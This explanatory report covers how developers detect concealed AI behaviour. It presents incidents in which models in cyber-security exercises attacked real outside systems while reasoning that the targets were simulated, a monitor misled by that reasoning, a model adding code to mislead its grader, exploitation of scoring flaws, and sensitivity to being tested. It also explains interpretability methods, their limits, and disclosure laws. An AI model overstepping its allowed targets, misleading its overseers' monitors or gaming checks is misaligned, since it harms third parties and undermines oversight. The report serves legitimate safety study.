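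The main worry is that this honesty may not carry over to real use. The judge can reward only what it can check, and a model that recognises training might confess only during training. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts. The experts disagreed about how well such training would generalise, but many thought that with enough effort it could become a central part of oversight.

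A confession also requires the model to know what it did. If the purchasing manager's agent favours Norwood out of a habit it cannot detect, it can honestly deny any favouritism.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to decide how much to believe its models' written reasoning about the four cases in which supposedly isolated cyber-security exercises had live internet access.

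| Model | What followed | What its reasoning stated about the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its assigned target shut down | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
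| Opus 4.7 | Copied and altered user records at a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's machine after trying and failing to end the task | Part of the exercise |

On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic described the first three incidents and largely accepted the models' stated beliefs. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

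In September, Anthropic added the fourth case and withdrew that reading in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It conceded that it had based strong claims about Claude's beliefs only on what Claude said it believed.

One reason was a comparison in which researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result its tools had returned during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to come from real systems. During the incident, when the model saw the results in context, it explained this evidence away, and its reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real after only 1 per cent of its actions.

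### Resampling the worst incident

To find out whether the stated belief was driving the actions, Anthropic used *resampling*:

1. The researchers pick a point in the transcript, such as the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and delete everything after it.
2. They make several versions of what remains. One is unchanged, one contains added signs that the network is real, and one contains added signs that it is fake.
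3. They run the model many times from the end of each version, because its output varies from run to run. Another model plays the part of the tools.
4. A grading model records what each continuation states about the network and whether it takes the harmful action.
5. The researchers compare the rates across the versions.

A belief that the network was fake does not seem to explain why Mythos 5 went ahead. Just before the model committed to going ahead, signs that the network was real raised the share of continuations that acknowledged a possibly real target from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the share that went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent.

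The belief did affect the model's behaviour, though. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. The model apparently had to be nearly certain that the host was live before it would stop.

The model's tendency to continue what it was already doing probably contributed. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent when given three turns earlier.

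Resampling also weakened the encouraging part of the July account. When Anthropic reran the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. For this model, however, the stated belief did affect behaviour. The model always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when the statement was that it was simulated.

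Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so further evidence made no difference. A notice on the target system that access was not permitted cut the share of runs that touched the system from about 69 to 23 per cent, and an instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

Each continuation in these experiments starts from a transcript in which the model has already begun to misbehave, which may encourage further misbehaviour. The added evidence may look artificial, and models did most of the grading. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in differences between versions than in any single rate. It has released the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

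### Asking the model during the incident

The researchers also cut the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 at each one whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, up to about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that possibility, but almost none did by the time it published.

The answers depended on how the researchers asked. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers and in 27 per cent when told that its operators would not read the reply. When it acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 per cent. At least some of these answers cannot have been honest reports of a settled belief. Opus 4.7 was more forthcoming. It initially claimed authorisation in 75 per cent of answers,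 but always admitted that it had none when asked who had granted it.

### A monitor that believed the reasoning

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its new live monitors, which block attempts to leave a sandbox, caught them reliably. An offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the chain of thought led it to classify the environment as simulated and the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

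In the internal research model's case, the same monitor would probably have found nothing if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. Removing the reasoning from every review would therefore prevent some misses but cause others. It would be safer to review each transcript twice, with and without the chain of thought, and investigate when the verdicts differ. This would roughly double the cost and raise more false alarms.

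### Whether biased reasoning is concealment

Anthropic calls what Mythos 5 did *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified what it was already doing. This was concealed behaviour in the sense used here, because pre-release audits had not revealed how severe it could be and the model's reasoning kept one monitor from detecting it. These could both be true even if the model did not intend to hide anything.

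Whether the behaviour was deceptive is much less clear. The strongest evidence for deception is that the model admitted more when it thought its operators would not see the reply, which suggests it was responding to what they would learn. But Anthropic describes this effect as not large. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and no attempt to hide evidence of its actions. Tools that read the model's activations gave only weak evidence of unspoken doubts. People who have talked themselves into something can also give inconsistent answers without planning to deceive.

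Anthropic did not find a definite cause of the biased reasoning, but training seems to affect it. When training Mythos 5, Anthropic omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, partly because it feared they made models lazy. It now calls the omission a mistake. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

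Newer models also took severely harmful actions less often in simulated versions of the incident. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. The newer models did this only after writing that the environment was a simulation. They were right, so the test cannot show how they would behave if they mistook a real network for a simulation.

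### How long the evidence will last

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), whose co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, described readable reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity. In May 2026, AISI concluded in a report that oversight depends on properties of today's models that are likely to erode unless developers act. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening in AISI's tests of new models, some faster than the institute had expected.

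Pachocki, whose company has relied on written reasoning more than on any other way of checking alignment, agrees that it is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at working without it. He still hopes that researchers can improve monitorability, partly by combining written reasoning with evidence from activations.

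OpenAI's staff attribute the fall in Astra's monitorability to greater intelligence, but *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that the drop is too large for that explanation alone. The commentary predicts that if greater capability is the only cause, this kind of monitoring will fail within a year unless somebody improves it. Other causes would be better news, because developers could avoid them.

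*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method for training a model so that its chain of thought retains as much information as possible about its output. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, including some trained under direct pressure from a monitor. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models that had not lost monitorability on three safety benchmarks. But the method addresses missing information, and Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor with a plainly stated reason, so more complete reasoning might still have misled it.

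Jordan Taylor, lead author of AISI's May report, personally thinks that overseers can usually catch today's models deliberately doing something bad, either from the chain of thought or because the model admits it. He considers behaviour that a model is not aware of much harder to catch, and biased reasoning may be an example.

The experts AISI interviewed also disagreed about whether developers will adopt designs that reason in activations instead of text. If developers do, much of the reasoning that monitors now read will no longer be in words.

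## Reading the model's internal activity

At each layer, a model produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each piece of text it processes. These numbers, called activations, carry every intermediate result the model uses to reach an answer, whether or not it writes that result down. An examiner with white-box access can copy all the activations, but still has to work out what they mean.

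### Linear probes

A probe measures how strongly one chosen property is present. To build a linear probe for deception, an examiner does the following:

1. Collect responses from the model and label each one honest or deceptive.
2. Run the model on each response and save the activations *h* from one layer.
3. Find a list of weights *w* and a threshold *b* so that the score *w·h*, the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, is above *b* for most deceptive responses and below *b* for most honest ones.
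4. Compute the score for new responses and flag those above *b*.

Suppose a probe uses two activations, which average (1, 2) in honest responses and (3, 1) in deceptive ones. A common choice for *w* is the deceptive average minus the honest one, (2, −1). The honest average then scores 2×1 − 1×2 = 0 and the deceptive average scores 2×3 − 1×1 = 5, so the examiner might set the threshold halfway, at 2.5. A new response with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, so the probe flags it.

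The examiner checks a probe on labelled responses that it was not trained on. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A high AUROC shows that the probe found some difference between the two sets, but that difference may not be deception. If all the lies in the training set were about money, the probe may have learned to detect money. A better check therefore uses kinds of deception that were absent from the training set.

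In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried probes on the sleeper agents, whose backdoors had survived safety training. They built one probe from two short texts, one in which the model answers yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and one in which it answers no. The probe detected the backdoor behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the researchers had used no examples of the backdoor or its trigger. They cautioned that planting the backdoor might have made it unusually easy to detect. Smith and colleagues also doubt that success with these models would carry over to strategic deception, since the models may only have been acting on a conditioned reflex.

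In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, using simple role-play and instructions to be honest or dishonest. They tested the probes on more realistic scenarios, such as concealing insider trading and underperforming on purpose. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat, the best probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

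A probe's accuracy also depends on the model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments about factual questions from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, but reached 70 to 80 per cent accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90 per cent on versions of these trained to reason. The researchers also removed each direction a probe had found and searched for another, finding 20 directions that encoded deception in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. A probe may use any of these directions, and some may not work for other kinds of lie.

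By 2026 probes were in everyday use against a different problem, cyberattacks. Anthropic uses them in the classifiers that block these attacks in its released models. When it tested the classifiers on the actions in three of its summer incidents, each one flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. The classifiers had been off during the incidents because they flag so much of what happens in a cyber-security exercise. An attack is easier to label than a lie because the label does not depend on what the model believes.

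### Rare deception and false alarms

Even an accurate probe gives mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Let *r* be the share of responses that are deceptive, *c* the share of these that the detector catches, and *f* the share of other responses that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are right is

*rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

The table applies this to a million responses, 100 of them deceptive. The first row is the earlier example of a monitor, whose error rates are close to those of the 2025 probe. The other rows show how much a lower false-alarm rate would help, provided that the detector still caught as many real cases:

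| False-alarm rate | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

A developer could also require two detectors to agree. If each had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and their mistakes were independent, about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain. But two probes on the same model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Pairing a probe with a monitor that reads only the text comes closer to independence.

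Counting alarms would not help either. With 1 per cent false alarms, a model that never deceived would set off about 10,000 alarms in a million responses, and one that deceived 100 times would set off about 10,094. Chance alone moves the total by about 100 either way, so the developer could not tell the two models apart.

The same detector is far more useful in an audit designed to provoke deception. If 100 of 1,000 test responses are deceptive, it catches 95 and raises nine false alarms. However, its error rates on unfamiliar test scenarios may differ from those on the data used to set the threshold.

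### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the examiner thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead breaks a layer's activations into parts without using labels. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that researchers think a model represents more concepts at each layer than the layer has activations, so the concepts overlap and each activation contributes to many of them. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these concepts.

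The autoencoder is a small network that turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *f*, then uses *f* to rebuild the activation as *ĥ*:

*f* = max(0, *Ah* + *a*)
*ĥ* = *Bf* + *b*

Training sets *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* to make the following as small as possible:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is a penalty, with strength λ, that keeps most entries of *f* at zero for any one activation. Researchers call these entries *features*, and often find that a feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a place or a pattern of grammar.

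Features have no labels after training, and training does not reward them for being understandable. Because there can be millions of features, researchers label them automatically, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes. A language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and proposes a label, which is then scored on how well it fits. Šekrst and Geld point out that a label can predict when a feature will be active even if it describes only something that tends to accompany the feature.

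Changing a feature is a stronger check on its label. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed it and put in a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong label would probably have failed this test. The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, but the answer came from the model itself. This kind of analysis takes a lot of human work for each prompt.

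### Steering vectors

Steering also changes activations, but it does not require a dictionary of features:

1. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For example, one prompt states that the model is being tested and the other does not.
2. They subtract the average activations for the second kind of prompt from those for the first. The result is the steering vector, *v*.
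3. While the model is working on something else, they replace its activations *h* with *h* + α‖*h*‖*v*/‖*v*‖.

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so α = 0.1 adds a change one tenth as large as the activation, and a negative α steers the model in the opposite direction. The researchers then compare the steered model's behaviour with its behaviour without steering and, ideally, with its behaviour when steered by a random vector of the same size.

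Anthropic has used steering to find out how its models behave when they are less able to recognise a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that features related to evaluations became more active over the later stages of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. Steering against these features made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested, and sometimes increased its misaligned responses. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing the model's recognition of tests made it more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models, a result Anthropic called moderately concerning.

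These experiments suggest that ordinary test results make some models look better than they are. But a vector for being tested may also capture other differences between the two kinds of prompt, such as general caution, and removing caution could cause bad behaviour by itself. Vectors unrelated to testing can have such effects. *Section 4b* of the same summary reports that steering Mythos Preview towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. To attribute a change to test recognition, researchers need to show that other vectors of the same strength do not produce it.

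The effect may also be small. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this distinction had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

### Models that describe activations in words

The newest method produces sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two altered copies of the model they want to examine:

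1. The *verbaliser* receives one activation *h* in place of a word and writes a description of it, less than 500 tokens long.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and produces a copy, *ĥ*.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close copy, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring the copy closer.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

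FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

A system that ignored the description and always produced the average activation, *h̄*, would score 0, and one that copied the activation perfectly would score 1. The researchers' versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward does not require readable English, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text. The researchers therefore first train the verbaliser to imitate summaries written by Claude, and penalise it for drifting from that style. They also checked whether the descriptions carried a hidden code between the two copies. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the score, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the text.

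The method needs no labels or prior suspicion of a problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian long before the answer began, as if the user were a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Few interpretability results can be checked this well, because here the descriptions pointed to a fact outside the model that the researchers could look up.

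Researchers can also edit a description to test whether the model's output changes. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and a description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made similar changes to related words. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two outputs as a steering vector. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

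Other tools turn activations into text, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two. The *logit lens* treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it came from the last layer, and lists the words it would make most likely. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about activations, such as whether they represent the situation as a test. Anthropic tried activation oracles in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question could shift their own oracles' scores by 10 per cent. The oracles also gave confident but invented answers, and the question itself can supply material for them.

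### Descriptions that are wrong

Activation descriptions also contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a specific source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring positions were more reliable. They advise reading the descriptions for themes. An examiner can check claims about the input against the input itself, but has no similar way to check claims about what the model is thinking.

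Training does not stop descriptions of a model's activations from including false claims. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that in other models the standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Chen's alternative trains the reconstructor to predict the whole range of activations that fit a description. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the increase in unsupported details.

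Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. Using both for a short final phase of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but the descriptions became vague and hedged when both were used throughout a long run.

Šekrst and Geld object to the method's basic criterion, arguing that a close copy shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does. A telephone number can likewise identify a person without describing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their reward does not require true explanations, so they confirm their findings by other methods. The objection is therefore strongest when someone treats a description as direct evidence of a model's thoughts.

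### Unspoken recognition of tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions of Opus 4.6's internal activity to look for cases where the model recognised a test without saying so. They sampled 50 positions from each response and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

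Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. The measure rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered the model away from it. When they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every case, although some differences were within the margin of error.

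Šekrst and Geld accept that these checks show some internal state that distinguishes tests from real use, but not that this state must be a belief about being tested, because a state that tracked artificial-looking prompts would respond to the same changes. The measure can also miss cases where the model recognises a test. In an evaluation that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the measure flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written remarks did. The researchers recommend using it only to compare evaluations or conditions.

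The 43 per cent that cheema reported for Mythos 5.2 may also understate how often the model recognised a test, because it excludes transcripts in which recognition did not affect a choice.

### Activation evidence from Anthropic's incidents

During its incident in the summer of 2026, Mythos 5 kept writing that the network was simulated. Anthropic used two tools to look for unspoken doubts. The first, the *template lens*, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched sample. The second, a natural language autoencoder, produces text descriptions of activations. The model referred explicitly to a simulation in 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19 per cent) the descriptions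 indicated that the environment was real.

The two results are consistent with each other, but neither shows that the model was lying. The systems were real, so the activations may have reflected realistic details in the evidence without the model having concluded that the systems were real. The 19 per cent figure would also be more informative alongside the rate at which the descriptions call a simulated system real.

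Anthropic also looked for rationalisation in the answers to its follow-up questions. It found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 answers (4 per cent) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. One description referred to "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this phrase may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that the network was simulated.

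For the internal research model, Anthropic could compare answers in which the model carried on with answers in which it stopped. Of 300 answers, 225 included a statement that the model would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of these it carried on anyway. The signal appeared in ten of the 210, or about 5 per cent. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model treated the targets as real and stopped. If those were the other 15 answers, the same rate would predict fewer than one case among them, so finding none is weak evidence of a difference.

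Anthropic called the activation results for Mythos 5 weakly suggestive but inconclusive on their own. Unlike the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers, these results do not depend on the model reporting honestly. Anthropic still trusts them less, because researchers have less experience interpreting them and small choices in how they apply the tools can change the results.

### Whether a model can hide what it computes

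A model that lies only when it will not be caught has to keep track of the truth and of what its overseers know. The computation that produces its text has to include this information, even if the text leaves it out. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) bases its case for white-box tools on this argument.

A team at a non-profit research group trained a model to always use the word "incidentally" when answering physics questions. The model convincingly denied having this goal unless the prompt contained a password. A monitor that reads only text may have no evidence in such a case. It also has to be both capable and trustworthy. Another of the team's models judged dangerous transcripts accurately, except for some of its own, which it declared safe. A linear probe, by contrast, has no aims and doesn't need a stronger model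 to run it.

This argument shows that the information exists, but not that it can be read. Linear probes can extract only properties that correspond to a direction in the activations. The choice of layer also affects what can be read. In one audit, descriptions of activations from just before the model's midpoint mentioned the model's hidden aim, while descriptions from two thirds of the way through mentioned only specific habits that resulted from that aim. Bazzani and Mossing found that a secret word appeared mainly at the start of a model's reply, while signs of a fabricated result were spread throughout the fabricated passage. Describing every position in a long transcript takes too much computation, and averaging many positions together makes the secret word harder to find.

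Some concealed behaviour may not appear in the activations when the examiner looks. A backdoor is stored in the weights, and the model may compute nothing related to it until the trigger appears. If the purchasing manager's agent favours Norwood out of habit, its activations may not represent any intention to mislead her. FAR.AI's team accepts that a model could learn to deny by reflex that it is misaligned, and limits its claim to more strategic deception.

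A detector also has to learn from real cases, and researchers have few that they can label with confidence. Most training examples come from role-play or models told to lie. Smith and colleagues point out that reflexive and strategic deception may have little in common internally, so a detector that works perfectly on one could miss the other. The shortage of real cases would also affect detectors that read only text. FAR.AI's team thinks a probe may generalise less well than a text-reading monitor, which starts with a language model's broad knowledge of the world.

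The detector may also have to withstand training. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) reports that language models can learn to hide from activation monitors they have never encountered. FAR.AI's team expects this to be difficult in ordinary reinforcement learning, partly because suppressing representations the model needs for other tasks tends to make it less capable, and partly because ordinary training puts more pressure on a model's outputs than on its activations. In the team's experiments, models adapted surprisingly little against the probes.

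The two results are compatible, because a model may be able to learn to hide even if ordinary training doesn't teach it to. But a malicious developer could deliberately train a model to conceal its behaviour, and the theorems on undetectable backdoors show that, for some simple networks, no efficient examination of the weights would find such a backdoor. An honest developer has a reason to keep at least one detector out of training, as with the rule against grading written reasoning.

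### How reliable interpretability can be

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and is one of Smith's co-authors, argued in a 2025 essay that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Its tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so an examiner who finds no deception cannot rule it out. He still wanted to use interpretability as one of several layers of protection, and thought that methods without access to a model's internals could not provide high reliability either.

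The later figures support his point about the unexplained part. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 means that the reconstruction misses 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in one layer's activations, and it does not cover the other layers. A rare concealed aim could be in the missing part.

Interpretability has been more successful at generating leads. *Section 4a* of the Mythos Preview summary reports that white-box tools regularly revealed signs of rule-breaking and concealment during forbidden actions, even when the written reasoning contained none. In one case, the model used a macro as a shortcut, which its instructions prohibited, and added a line of code stating that it had not used one. In descriptions of the model's activations, this line appeared as a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

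Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had agents audit a version of the model from the first auditing game. The model exploited known flaws in how its answers were scored during training. Agents with descriptions of the model's activations could discover this without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent noticed chocolate in an unlikely recipe, then found descriptions that mentioned it as a known bias of the scoring system. Agents with a sparse autoencoder found a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the general idea of exploiting flaws in the scoring.

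The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. They also gave no benefit when agents could search the first-stage training data, where the incriminating documents were easy to find. In AuditBench, the most successful tool used only the model's text.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal things that the model cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so descriptions can add less on these tasks. Every score improved early in training, but some later declined even as reconstruction kept improving.

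Predicting what a model would do in other circumstances is harder. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, descriptions had to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor their improved design helped. They also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several activation-reading methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information about this. An auditor looking for concealed behaviour needs this kind of prediction, for example whether the purchasing manager's agent would offer a rival the same slot if Norwood had not asked for it. For now, she would learn more by swapping the suppliers' names and running the request again.

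When deception is rare, a monitor must have a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 for even half of its alarms to be correct, and none of these results comes close. They justify using activations to decide what to investigate, but not to rule out deception. FAR.AI's team hopes that better probes and much larger, more varied datasets will narrow the gap. The team adds that AI companies may already have evidence of how well their monitoring works at scale, but outside researchers cannot see it unless the companies share it.

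## Laws and practices that require disclosure

AI companies have information about their models that outsiders cannot see, such as how often their monitors raise an alarm in real use. Several laws now require companies to disclose some of this information, and companies publish more voluntarily. These arrangements differ in who must disclose, what they disclose, who receives it and who checks it. In the Volkswagen case, American rules specified the first three, but regulators had no independent way to check what the company declared.

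### Five regimes

California was the first state to pass a law specifically about the safety of the most advanced AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law, SB 53, covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York uses the same compute threshold. Frontier developers of any size have some duties to publish information and report incidents there, and large developers, with yearly revenue above $500 million, have additional duties.

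The European Union's AI Act applies to all providers of general-purpose models and imposes stricter rules on those with the most powerful models. Companies can sign a code of practice that sets out how to comply. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026.

| Regime | Who must disclose | What the public receives | Who receives incident reports, and how soon | Who checks |
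|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Frontier developers | Reports on new models; safety frameworks from large developers | State emergency services office, 15 days | That office and the attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York | As in California | New office in the state's financial regulator, 72 hours | That office and the attorney general |
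| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | As in California, with frameworks and audit summaries from 2028 | Emergency management agency and attorney general, 72 hours | Independent auditors from 2028; the attorney general |
| EU AI Act and code, from August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models | A summary of the training data | AI Office and national authorities, 5 days for a serious cyber-security breach, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office |
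| US accord, from September 2026 | Six companies | A roadmap for safety controls | No duty to report | Auditors the companies hire |

The three states differ mainly in whether they require an audit. New York's lawmakers considered requiring one, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final act left it out, along with protection for whistleblowers. Illinois's law includes both. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in revenue must pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. This requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft adds that the auditor may have no financial interest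 in the developer, and that the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The law firm Cooley (2026) regards this as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their procedures work. But the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework. The company behind the purchasing manager's agent could promise ten tests in its framework, none of them for favouritism, and pass its audit while the agent keeps giving Norwood the best appointments.

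The American accord also relies on auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor also assesses it, and a committee of the company's own board receives all the reports, including the auditor's. The accord creates no regulatory duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

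In December the companies agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting. The agreed dates include no deadline for auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, which is a fair question even though her firm sells this kind of assurance.

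The federal government also reviews frontier models under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. The framework's rules are themselves secret, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the President in September to publish them.

### When deception becomes a reportable incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of *critical safety incident*. Three of them require actual harm, such as a death after somebody steals a model's weights. The fourth does not, and it is the provision that bears most directly on concealed behaviour. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, it covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring". New York's amended act has a nearly identical clause, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements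 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows. A developer has to report such behaviour only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The model deceives its developer. Deceiving a user is not enough.
2. The deception serves to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
3. It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.
4. It demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

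An agent that lies to the purchasing manager for Norwood's benefit fails the first condition and almost certainly the fourth. The evaluation exception is sensible because, without it, a developer would have to report every test that elicited deception and might run fewer of them. The exception is also narrow. It would probably not cover the transcript entries falsified by the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were in a test of hacking skill that was not designed to elicit deception. It is less clear that those entries were meant to subvert OpenAI's monitoring, since the only reason any of the agents gave was to trick an automated scorer.

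The fourth condition leaves the most room for judgement, and the developer makes that judgement first. A model that hides a small mistake from its developer has done no catastrophic damage, but the same tendency might matter a great deal in a more capable successor, so one company could report it while another could reasonably decline. The phrase "deceptive techniques" also raises the problem of attribution again. Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, but Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

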